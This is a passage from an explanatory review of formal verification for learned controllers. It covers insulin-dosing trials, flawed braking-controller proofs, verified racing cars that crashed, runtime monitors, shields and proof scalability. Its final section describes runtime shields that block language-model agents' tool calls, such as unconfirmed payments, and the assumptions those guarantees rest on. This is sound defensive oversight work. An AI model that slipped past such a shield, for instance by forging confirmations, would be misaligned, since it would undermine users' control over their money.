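In tests with real pumps and a real catheter, the system delivered food dyes, used in place of drugs, faster than manual control did. But the work includes no proof that the learned policy is safe, and the model covers delivery only up to the catheter's tip, so it cannot predict how a patient will respond.

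### What has reached patients

No learned dosing controller with a formal safety proof appears to have treated a patient, though learned controllers without one have. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in which a learned system set insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and no one had severely low blood sugar.

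The trial had no control group, so other aspects of the patients' care may explain part of the improvement. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal an uncommon harm. Even if 17 per cent of such patients would suffer severe hypoglycaemia, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the sixteen did.

Most other learned systems are at an earlier stage. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses hospital records and expert review to compare a policy with clinicians. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review of systems that don't require patients to announce their meals, describes a reinforcement learning controller tested on virtual patients.

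Commercial automated insulin systems rely on other safeguards. Many are "hybrid" systems, which adjust insulin automatically but still rely on the user to announce meals. Shmarov and colleagues note that some commercial devices use PID control, which is far simpler than a neural network. According to Kwon and colleagues, pumps commonly suspend insulin when glucose is low and limit new doses while earlier ones are still active. The team's own rule-based shield made overall control worse, but this is weak evidence against commercial pumps because the team added its rules to policies trained without them.

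Developers also test these systems in simulation and then in clinical trials. In *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for pre-clinical trials. They argued that nobody knew how safe any automated insulin system was, because serious harm is so rare that it is hard to measure. Their method models an individual patient's body and eating habits and focuses the simulations on the rare combinations that lead to dangerous glucose levels. It estimates the risk for that patient but does not prove that the controller is safe.

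Regulators have not settled how to assess systems that learn. Festor and colleagues report that the FDA has proposed a framework for overseeing these systems throughout their use, and that regulators recognise the need for better safety guidance. O'Kelly and colleagues found that many people with type 1 diabetes were already modifying their devices with unregulated open-source software. These users reported better results than with standard care, but the evidence was anecdotal.

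## How do specification errors get past a proof?

A theorem prover checks that a conclusion follows from a model and a specification, but not whether the model resembles the world or the specification includes everything that matters. Platzer gives the example of an engineer who proves a property of a bouncing ball and then renames the file "car". The proof is still correct, but it doesn't make any car safer. Most real errors are harder to spot because the model is nearly right.

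A correct proof can support a false belief about a controller in at least five ways:

- The specification lacks a requirement or states it wrongly. One insulin study checked only for high glucose, so a massive overdose could pass. A rule can also change its meaning when someone translates it from ordinary language into logic.
- The horizon or the set of starting states is too small, as in the cart-pole proof that covered ten steps of a 200-step task.
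- The model omits a behaviour. The first ACAS X proofs assumed that the other aircraft never changes its vertical speed.
- The assumptions do the controller's work, because they exclude the situations in which it would fail. A braking controller for a self-driving car, described next, is an example.
- The proof treats sensor readings as true. Some racing cars with verified controllers crashed because shiny surfaces confused their lidar.

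### A faulty braking controller with a correct proof

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, study a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle in its path. They model the system as a loop with four steps:

1. The environment places an obstacle somewhere ahead.
2. The driving software, which could be a neural network, proposes an acceleration.
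3. A safety controller accepts the proposal or overrides it with hard braking.
4. The car moves for one control cycle.

The property to prove is that the car never passes the obstacle. No controller can stop a fast car for an obstacle that appears a metre ahead, so the model assumes in step 1 that the gap to the obstacle is at least v²/(2b), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v with braking b. The logic discards every run that breaks this assumption.

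The safety controller is faulty because it checks only that the car would not reach the obstacle during one more cycle of full acceleration, and ignores how fast the car would then be going. Suppose the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and accelerates at up to 2, and each cycle lasts one second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the controller permits another second of full acceleration because the car would travel only 21 metres, even though it is already too close to stop in time. The proof does not cover this case because the model excludes every state in which the car is moving at that speed and is less than 40 metres from the obstacle.

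A real car could easily get into such a state. Suppose it starts with a gap of 41 metres, which the model allows. After one second of acceleration, it has covered 21 metres and is moving at 22 metres per second. The obstacle is now 20 metres away, but the car needs 48.4 metres to stop. The model, however, places the obstacle again at the start of the next cycle, at least 48.4 metres ahead of the car. An obstacle that is supposed to be stationary has therefore moved forward by at least 28.4 metres. With these numbers, a modelled car moving faster than 11 metres per second never has to brake.

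KeYmaera X correctly accepts the proof. The invariant is "the car has not passed the obstacle". Every cycle is assumed to begin with room to stop, and within that cycle the controller either stays short of the obstacle or brakes, so the invariant always holds. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller. From the second cycle on, the controller's own earlier decisions determine whether the car has room to stop, yet the proof still assumes that it does. The assumption looks harmless because it excludes only situations in which no controller could stop.

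The paper's first theorem rules out exploiting controllers by adding a condition on the invariant. The engineer states which changes the environment must always be free to make, and the model must permit those changes from every state in the invariant. Here, the obstacle must be able to stay where it is or move further away. The invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" fails this condition because it includes the state where the car is moving at 22 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, and the model doesn't allow the obstacle to stay where it is in that state.

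The stronger invariant used for the cart and the wall, "the car has room to stop", meets the condition. With it, the prover can no longer prove the faulty controller safe, because one cycle of acceleration can leave the car without room to stop. The corrected controller accelerates only if the gap covers the distance travelled in the next cycle plus the stopping distance afterwards. At 20 metres per second, the required gap is 21 + 48.4 = 69.4 metres, whereas the faulty controller required only 21.

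The condition tests the proof as well as the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues could also prove the corrected controller safe with the weak invariant, but that proof fails the condition too. The theorem still relies on the engineer's list of changes. If the list only allows obstacles to stay still or move away, the engineer can't learn from the theorem that a real one might roll towards the car.

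### Assumptions that leave the controller nothing to do

In another version of the model, Selvaraj and colleagues add a design rule that forbids the driving software from proposing an acceleration that would carry the car further than its current braking distance in one cycle. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car can't reach it within the cycle. The proof succeeds with the same faulty safety controller, and it would succeed with no safety controller at all. The researchers call this an unchallenged controller.

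In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no run satisfies them all. The claim that no run is unsafe is then vacuously true, because it covers no runs. An engineer can check for this by proving that at least one run satisfies both the assumptions and the property.

The model with the design rule passes that check because a car that never moves satisfies the property. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the rule prevents it from ever moving.

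The second theorem therefore requires a run that goes wrong without the controller. In that run, the environment and the driving software break the invariant from a state that satisfies it, and the car's motion does not restore it. Such a run shows that the controller is needed in at least one case, but one case is enough to satisfy the theorem, so the controller could still be untested in most of the situations that matter.

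### Verified racing cars that crashed

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues compared proofs with real drives. They used reinforcement learning to train twelve neural networks that steer a small racing car through corridors with right-angled turns, based on 21 lidar readings. They could verify seven of the twelve. The proofs guarantee that a car starting anywhere within a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough for one turn.

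The proofs assume that each lidar ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. In the real corridor, shiny surfaces deflected some rays, and the readings then looked as if the wall had a gap. The team drove each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. DDPG and TD3 are the two learning algorithms they used:

| Controllers | Drives without a crash, surfaces covered | Drives without a crash, surfaces exposed |
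|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 4 unverified, trained with DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 unverified, trained with TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces exposed, one verified controller crashed in all ten drives and another in eight. With the surfaces covered, about 90 per cent of drives were safe, which Ivanov and colleagues take as evidence that the proofs hold in practice when the lidar model is accurate. However, the unverified controllers did just as well in the covered corridor. In the exposed corridor, the choice of learning algorithm mattered far more than verification.

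The verification process contained a warning that did not appear in the verdict. The verifier had to split the range of starting positions into pieces, and the two controllers that later failed needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres, compared with 0.5 for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues note that a need for smaller pieces can mean that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input.

The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but could not train a controller that handled the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

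### Testing the proof before the controller runs

Checking that at least one run exists takes little effort and detects contradictory assumptions, but it doesn't detect either braking error because both models have runs that satisfy the property.

An engineer can also give the prover controllers that it should reject. The simplest test is to use no controller at all. This immediately exposes the unchallenged controller but misses the exploiting controller. At 1 metre per second, the exploiting controller's model can place an obstacle 10 centimetres ahead, and a car without a safety controller would hit it. The proof fails, as it should, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the model is sound. To find the error this way, the engineer would have to try a controller that looks only one cycle ahead, but they don't yet know to look for that fault.

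Checking deliberately broken controllers against a specification can reveal missing requirements. If a controller that gives ten times the right dose of insulin satisfies the specification, the specification needs a minimum blood glucose level. However, this test only finds the gap if someone thinks to try an overdose.

A short horizon or a small set of starting states is easier to notice because the theorem specifies both. Correcting either mostly takes more computation, sometimes a lot.

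### Comparing the world with the model

Other errors show up only when the system runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime checks, called monitors, from a verified model and proves them correct. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control used monitors of this kind.

Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose that the tank holds 10 litres, the level is at 9, and the controller adjusts the flow at least every 2 seconds. There are three monitors:

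- The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. Here it rejects any inflow above 0.5 litres per second, because a higher inflow could fill the tank before the next decision.
- The model monitor compares what happened with what the equations predict. An inflow of 0.2 litres per second should raise the level to 9.4 litres in 2 seconds. If the sensor reads 9.8, the proof no longer applies, perhaps because a valve leaks.
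- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second, it permits at most 0.4.

If a monitor's check fails, a verified fallback action takes over. Monitoring only the safety property would detect a problem too late, for example after a tank had already overflowed. The model monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened, so a prediction monitor is needed. The prediction monitor's guarantee requires a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model between checks. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety without such a limit.

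Monitors are good at exposing behaviour that the model omits. Platzer's proof about the bouncing ball assumes the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so any real ball violates the resulting monitor. Mitsch and Platzer suggest that engineers treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision. The checks are also small. The controller monitor for the tank has 12 arithmetic and logical operators, and a ground robot's has 108. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used a chain of proofs to turn verified monitors into machine code, and tested the result on commodity robot hardware. The proofs rule out errors in translating the mathematics into software, so safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model.

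For the exploiting controller, however, Selvaraj and colleagues point out that a monitor would react too late. The car accelerates when the gap is 41 metres. One second later, the monitor detects that the obstacle is closer than the model allows, but by then the car needs 48.4 metres to brake and has only 20. With the unchallenged controller, a monitor might make the car brake unnecessarily.

A monitor also can't detect a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down. And it depends on the same sensors as the controller. It might flag a wall that seems to vanish between two lidar readings, but if a sensor always overestimates distances by 20 centimetres, the car's movements still match the equations and the monitor won't detect the error.

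### Learning with several candidate models

When engineers don't know which model is right, they can prepare several. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a method in which each candidate model has its own verified controller and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and after each step it discards the candidates that failed to predict what happened. For example, if a car's brakes might slow it by 4 or 5 metres per second squared, the agent allows 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second until the car's braking rules out the weaker value. A variant of the algorithm favours actions that help to tell the candidates apart.

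Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning if one of the candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than their earlier method, which relied on a single model. It also earned more reward.

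This approach addresses behaviour omitted from one model only if another candidate model includes it. If none of the candidates is accurate, the agent may discard them all. The published algorithm then permits every action, because every action is "safe under all remaining models" when no models remain. The safety guarantee is vacuous in this case, so a practical version would need a fallback.

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace the list of candidates with a continuous family. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the commanded one. The shield starts with cautious bounds on the unknown values and narrows them as noisy measurements arrive, so it gradually permits more actions. Each update uses part of a fixed budget for the probability of error, which was one in ten million per episode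 in most of the experiments.

The shielded agents never crashed in any of the four simulated case studies. One was a variant of ACAS X in which the other aircraft either cooperates or has to be treated as hostile. Without a shield, the agent crashed an average of 987 times during training and 25 times in tests. With the adaptive shield, it earned almost the same reward as without one (6.6 against 6.7), compared with 4.5 under a shield that could not learn.

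The guarantee holds if the real system belongs to the model family and the measurement errors follow the stated distribution. Several of the examples assume normally distributed noise, which poorly describes the error when a lidar reading shows open space where there is a wall. This method would therefore not have protected the racing cars without a better sensor model.

### Asking what could go wrong

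Domain experts are most likely to notice a missing requirement. In a hazard analysis, they list possible harms and then work out which decisions would cause them. Festor and colleagues used a similar approach to define the four hazardous decisions for the AI Clinician. Nobody could have derived these from the system's reward or from a model of the patient.

Experts can disagree about where to set the limits, as they did over blood pressure, and they can overlook a hazard. Hazard analysis would also be unlikely to reveal the exploiting controller. "Stop before the obstacle" was the right requirement, and the assumption about braking distance was reasonable on its own. The error came from the way the assumption and the controller interacted over several cycles, and a doctor or a driving instructor has no particular reason to notice that interaction.

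### Errors in research and failures in the field

None of the flawed proofs described here is known to have led to an accident in service. Selvaraj and colleagues built their faulty models to illustrate the problem, the racing cars crashed in a test corridor, and researchers compared ACAS X with their proofs while it was in development.

Wrong assumptions have caused serious failures in the field, however. Nguyen, Hoque and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches*, describe three:

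- The Ariane 5 rocket failed on flight 501 because it reused software from Ariane 4, which had less thrust.
- Honda recalled 1.5 million vehicles because it had improved a transmission bearing without updating the control software. The problem went unidentified for five years.
- NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because part of the ground software used pound-force seconds where the specification required newton-seconds.

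Nguyen and colleagues don't mention a formal proof for any of these systems, so the failures are not evidence that verification failed. But the rocket and the recall show that a correct assumption can become false when someone changes the hardware. A proof about a car could stop applying for the same reason if a garage fitted weaker brakes.

Nguyen and colleagues built Hynger, a tool to catch such changes. It records runs of a system or its simulation, and another program infers rules that held throughout those runs, such as "this value never exceeds 50". In a test on a power converter, Hynger detected that a hardware change had violated a tolerance the software assumed. The inferred rules describe only the observed runs, so they must be proved separately before anyone can rely on them.

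### Do such errors undermine the approach?

One view is that these errors are an argument for formal proofs, because a written specification can be inspected and corrected. A neural network trained only on a reward has no such specification to correct. The faulty braking check is a single line, so Selvaraj and colleagues could identify the missing term, add it and prove the new version. The ACAS X researchers similarly replaced the assumption that a pilot would follow the first advisory forever.

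The opposing view is that a certificate encourages misplaced trust. KeYmaera X returned "proved" for both the faulty braking controller and the corrected one. A manager or regulator who sees only that result can't tell the two controllers apart, and may do less testing because of it. Selvaraj and colleagues themselves warn that such a proof could have catastrophic results in practice.

The worry about trust concerns how people behave, which none of these studies measured. But inspection alone is clearly not enough. Ivanov and colleagues wrote down their lidar model, yet all seven verified controllers received the same verdict, and the only hint of which two would fail was that the verifier needed smaller pieces for them. Ten short drives per controller in an ordinary corridor made the difference obvious. This is a good reason to test a proof's assumptions on the real system before relying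 on the proof, and a written list of those assumptions makes it much easier to decide what to test.

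## How large a system can be proved, and is simplification still needed?

A correct specification and an accurate model are of little use if the verifier can't finish the proof. König and colleagues' verifier ran out of memory on most of their trees for cart-pole, which has only four state variables. A realistic model of a drone has at least twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

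### What makes a proof expensive

The number of state variables, or dimensions, matters most for methods that divide the states into a grid. With 100 cells per dimension, the four-dimensional cart-pole needs 100⁴ = 10⁸ cells, which an ordinary computer can handle. The 12-dimensional drone needs 100¹² = 10²⁴ cells, which would take about 32 million years to check at a billion cells per second.

A verifier that computes reachable sets doesn't need the grid, because it follows only the states the system can reach. Its computing time depends on how often the set splits. A tree with L leaves can split each piece into up to L smaller ones at every step, giving up to Lᵏ pieces after k steps. The largest tree that Schilling and colleagues verified has 89 leaves and makes 30 decisions to steer a simulated drone along a corridor, so the worst case is more than 10⁵⁸ pieces. The proof took at most 6.5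 minutes, because a piece usually lies entirely on one side of a threshold and so isn't split. König and colleagues reduce the number of pieces further by discarding any that lies inside another with the same action, which loses no information.

The pieces can also grow too large to be useful. Suppose each step of the motion rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the verifier draws a new box at every step, after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set, and it will probably include an unsafe state that the system can't reach.

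Zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can tilt, follow such a rotation exactly. But a threshold in a tree usually cuts a zonotope into pieces that aren't zonotopes, so the verifier has to over-approximate them. König and colleagues therefore used boxes for cart-pole, where the tree splits the set constantly, and zonotopes for mountain car. Nonlinear motion causes errors with either shape. Schilling and colleagues enclose the motion in a polynomial plus a margin of error, and these margins can build up over a long horizon.

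### What theory rules out

Schilling and colleagues proved that verifying a tree controller for unlimited time is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This is true even when the action alone determines how the state changes, which is about the simplest environment possible. Such a system can simulate any computer program. A tree can test whether a number has reached zero and choose an action that raises or lowers it by one, and a machine with a few such counters can carry out any computation. A verifier that worked for every tree could therefore determine whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

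With a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. Deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, is another example. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

Replacing a neural network with a decision tree removes only part of the difficulty of verification. A verifier can check a single decision of a tree by going through the leaves one by one. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the same check is NP-complete for a neural network. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Over a long run, however, even a tree can be extremely hard to verify,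 because each decision affects which thresholds matter later.

These results describe the worst case, and particular trees can be much easier to verify. Besides the drone proof and the cart-pole proof over unlimited time, Schilling and colleagues verified that two trees, with seven and nine nodes, swing a two-link pendulum up to a required height. Each proof took under two minutes. Using the structure of the tree was essential. A general-purpose tool got stuck on the cart-pole problem at the fifth of 25 steps, where it first had to split the set. But apart from the drone's, none of their trees had more than nine nodes, and they acknowledge that the control tasks were relatively simple.

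### How shields reach billions of states

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states. But a twelve-dimensional grid with two billion cells has only about six cells per dimension, which is far too coarse for flying a drone. Shields work in complicated environments mainly because engineers leave whatever doesn't affect safety out of the model.

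Suppose a delivery drone flies over a city divided into 100 by 100 cells. A full model might also include 50 temperature levels and 10,000 possible destinations, for a total of five billion states. A shield that just prevents crashes into buildings needs only the drone's position, which gives 10,000 states. Since computing time grows linearly with the size of the model, this shield takes 500,000 times less computing time. The learned policy can still use the temperature and the destination to choose a good route.

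This saving is possible only when safety depends on a few features. If the drone must also avoid another aircraft, the shield has to track that aircraft's position too, and the model grows to 10⁸ states, or 10¹² with two other aircraft. According to the review, real applications may need much larger models than today's methods can handle.

### Proving the network itself

Neural network verifiers were slow in 2018, which was a strong argument for using decision trees instead. Developers now test newer verifiers every year on a shared set of neural controllers, over whole runs in which the network and its environment affect each other. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had four tools and twelve benchmarks.

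The most impressive result is for a drone with twelve state variables, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its starting position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 in every direction. The drone must climb to a height of about 1 and stay there, within a 50-step horizon. A tool called CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only when each starting value varied by no more than 0.004. Covering the full starting set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, separate proofs.

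For comparison, Schilling and colleagues' drone had six state variables. Earlier researchers had verified the network that Schilling's tree imitates, but only by dividing the starting set into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree was clearly easier to verify at the time. The two drones have different tasks and the proofs ran on different computers, so the 33 seconds can't be compared directly with the tree's time. Still, researchers can now prove properties of a network this size without first converting it to a tree.

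For some tasks, a tree may be harder to verify than a network. Schilling and colleagues note that a network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which helps to keep the reachable set together, whereas a tree can switch abruptly between actions. In the competition's version of cart-pole, the network's output sets the strength of the push. CORA's proof covers about 500 control steps and shows that the pole and cart are almost perfectly still between 8 and 10 seconds after the start. König and colleagues' trees, which push left or right at full strength, reached about 93 steps on average. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions have different physics and CORA's starting set had to be shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension, or under 3 per cent of its volume.

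No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although it has only four state variables. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from its target, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this curve. JuliaReach found a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved.

The tools also find real faults. One benchmark uses nine small networks for a simplified version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The tools proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision if its initial descent rate is 19.5 feet per second, and found near-collisions if the rate is 28.5.

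These controllers are all small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. A controller that steers from camera images is far larger. Progress has also slowed. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools proved or refuted essentially the same ones. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's longest proof falling from 40 minutes to 14.

Proofs for unlimited time need an invariant, and the review by Newcomb and Ochoa describes two ways to find one for a network. One method uses a network verifier for the controller and a separate solver for the environment. The other encloses the network's output in a polynomial plus a margin of error, then looks for a barrier certificate that works for every output within the margin. The second method simplifies the network only inside the proof, and the system still runs the original network. The margin covers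 every input in the region, so the proof avoids the kind of gap found between Farooq and Iqbal's drone networks and their trees.

### Training a network to be provable

How a network was trained can matter more than its size. In the competition's navigation benchmark, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. The developers trained two networks of the same size, one by ordinary reinforcement learning and one by a robust method. The robust method adjusts the network using a whole region of states around each example, so that small changes in the state have less effect on the action. The times to prove both networks safe were very different:

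| Tool | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

An engineer who plans to verify a controller, whether a network or a tree, should therefore take verification into account before training it. But robust training alone doesn't make a network safe. In a double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" violated its specification, which was stricter than the other controller's.

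The training objective can also include the proof, so that the network scores higher when a verifier can show that it stays safe for longer. Ma and colleagues do this for statistical guarantees. They note that earlier methods, which aimed at stronger proofs, scale poorly with the number of states and assume known or deterministic dynamics.

### Shielding only where the proof fails

A network that fails verification may still be safe in most situations. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 networks to steer an agent around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world, and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 test runs, but a verifier found situations in which each would collide. A shield prevented all collisions and changed at most 11 per cent of the actions, but it made the agents 31 to 40 times slower to run because it checked every decision against 1,000 logical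 formulas.

Their solution is to switch the shield off wherever the network is provably safe:

1. A fast sampling method divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't.
2. An exact verifier checks every region that looks safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a bad decision.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000, into a smaller number that the agent can look up quickly.
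4. While the agent runs, the shield is active only in those merged regions.

The merged regions include some inputs where the network is safe. The shield therefore checks more decisions than necessary, which wastes time but can't cause a collision.

The shield was then active for 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and the agents ran 13 to 22 times slower than without it. That is a large improvement, but the shield still accounts for almost all the running time. Exact verification took about two hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors, and an engineer would have to repeat it after any retraining.

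The second, more realistic test had a robot navigate using only its own sensors. The slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verification here to save time, so the regions without a shield were only probably safe. The method makes shields faster to run, but it still needs a shield and a model of the environment.

### What a statistical guarantee gives up

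Statistical methods can handle much larger systems. Ma and colleagues tested theirs on tasks with up to 72 dimensions, on networks with two or three layers of 256 neurons, and without equations of motion. Once the method has an error margin for its learned model, it samples N new starting states and counts the number V from which the policy stays safe even if the model is wrong by that margin. The probability that a run stays safe is at least

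(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here α is the permitted chance that the model's error exceeds the margin, and δ is the permitted chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. The square root accounts for the sample's limited size.

Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if the policy passes from all 2,000 starting states, the formula gives (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, but with these settings the method cannot rule out a failure rate of one in six. More data would help, but reducing the square root alone from 0.03 to 0.0001 would take about 184 million starting states. Random testing has the same problem with rare failures.

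The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps. On cart-pole, the policies kept a high guaranteed probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while policies from five other training methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Like the margins, the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the sampled ones, and it also assumes that the agent can observe the full state. Because it averages over starting states, a policy can meet it and still always fail from a small set of them. The cart-pole policy with 12 bad starts in 100 million would meet it. Accepting such a policy would be reasonable for many uses, but not if an opponent could choose the starting state.

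### When simplification is still worth it

The table compares some of the largest systems and longest horizons that each approach has reached:

| Source | Controller | What the proof covers | State variables | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilling and colleagues | Tree, 5 nodes | Pole stays upright | 4 | Unlimited |
| Schilling and colleagues | Tree, 177 nodes | Drone stays in a corridor and reaches its end | 6 | 30 steps |
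| Zhu and colleagues | Short programs | System stays within safe limits | Up to 18 | Unlimited |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Network, 192 hidden neurons | Drone reaches a height and holds it | 12 | 50 steps |

Trees do worse in this comparison than their reputation suggests. Programs have the strongest results, probably because their formulas are smooth and simple enough for a solver to find an invariant. Networks have now been verified on systems with more dimensions than trees have, though only over short horizons.

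Direct verification also avoids the performance loss that simplification often causes. On the simulated running and walking tasks, the extracted trees either had thousands of nodes or lost much of the network's reward, so an engineer would gain little by extracting one.

The better argument for simple controllers is that people can still read and repair them after the proof. Bastani and colleagues could repair their toy Pong tree by adding one node, and Marton and colleagues could see that a tree ignored its goal just by reading it. A verified network is still unreadable, and correcting it usually means retraining it, which can introduce faults elsewhere.

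For a controller with a dozen inputs and a few hundred neurons, simplification is therefore optional. It makes sense when engineers expect to inspect the controller, argue about it and change it often, and when the simple version performs almost as well. For a much larger network, neither direct verification nor simplification is currently practical, because the network is too large to verify and a faithful tree would be enormous. A shield or a backup controller can still provide a guarantee, but the engineer then has to simplify the environment instead of the controller.

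## Does the approach carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as functions that read email, run code, book flights or transfer money. At each step the model writes a message or a tool call, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model is the policy, and it has billions of parameters, so nobody can currently verify it directly or copy it faithfully into a decision tree. That leaves shields and backup controllers, and nearly all of those described so far rely on a model of the environment.

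For cart-pole, the state is four numbers and the model is a few equations. An agent that manages someone's email has no such list of variables, because its situation depends on every message in the inbox and every web page it might open. Nobody has equations for how a landlord will react to a message. The requirements are also stated in ordinary language. "Keep glucose between 70 and 180" is almost a formula, but "don't spend my money without asking" leaves open what counts as spending or asking.

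### Rules about what the agent does

Engineers avoid much of this difficulty by writing rules about the agent's actions instead of their consequences. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe typical rules that forbid transfers above a set amount, limit the agent to a list of approved tools, or require the user's agreement before a deletion. Many of these rules look only at the current call. "No payment before the user confirms" also depends on what happened earlier, so the shield needs a monitor that keeps track of the run. The rule can be written in temporal logic:

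always, for every payment x: if the agent makes x, the user confirmed x at some earlier time

The shield sits between the model and the payment tool. It checks each call before the call runs, and either allows it, blocks it or replaces it. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill of £84:

| Step | Event | Shield's response | Unused confirmations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the bill | Allow | None |
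| 2 | The agent tries to pay the electricity company £84 | Block, and tell the agent to ask the user | None |
| 3 | The user confirms £84 to the electricity company | Record the confirmation | One |
| 4 | The agent tries the payment again | Allow | None |
| 5 | The agent tries the same payment a third time | Block | None |

The formula above would allow the payment in step 5, because the user confirmed it earlier. The shield in the table follows a stricter rule, in which each confirmation covers one payment. Most users would probably want the stricter rule, but the English sentence could mean either. Kekatos and colleagues also discuss rules that tie an approval to a particular object or let it expire, for example after 24 hours.

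The proof for this shield uses the invariant that the number of payments made plus the number of unused confirmations always equals the number of confirmations given. A new confirmation adds one to each side. An allowed payment adds one payment and uses up one confirmation, so the total stays the same, and a blocked call changes nothing. The agent therefore never makes more payments than the user has confirmed, however long the run lasts and whatever the model writes.

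The shield needs no environment model because it can always block a payment, and blocking one never breaks the rule. Every state is therefore in the winning region, so the shield doesn't have to look ahead. The guarantee assumes that every payment goes through the shield and that confirmations come from the user, for example through a button in the app, and not from text the model has written.

Rules about consequences are much harder to enforce. Suppose the account holds £500, and £450 of rent will leave it automatically tomorrow. Paying the £84 bill today leaves £416, but the rent will then overdraw the account. The shield needs a model of future debits to enforce "never go overdrawn". A deadline causes a similar problem, because if the user wants the bill paid by Friday, refusing the payment is no longer always safe.

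If an agent follows a fixed workflow, an engineer can check every path in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that does this in under a second for workflows with up to 5,000 nodes. More than half of the 18 workflows the tool examined failed a policy that required human approval. But most agents in use decide their next step as they go, so there is no complete workflow to check.

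### Translating requirements into logic

Someone has to turn the user's sentence into a formula, and it is tempting to let a language model do it. A model might translate "no payment before the user confirms" as

always (if the agent pays, the user eventually confirms)

This formula is grammatical and mentions the right events, but it lets the agent pay first and ask afterwards, so a shield that enforced it perfectly could still fail to protect the user.

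Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck for the approach. Their best evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a task from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. PDDL describes the objects, the starting situation and the goal, so that a planning program can search for a sequence of actions. The benchmark checks whether each translation is equivalent to a correct one. Without examples, GPT-4o produced grammatically valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent.

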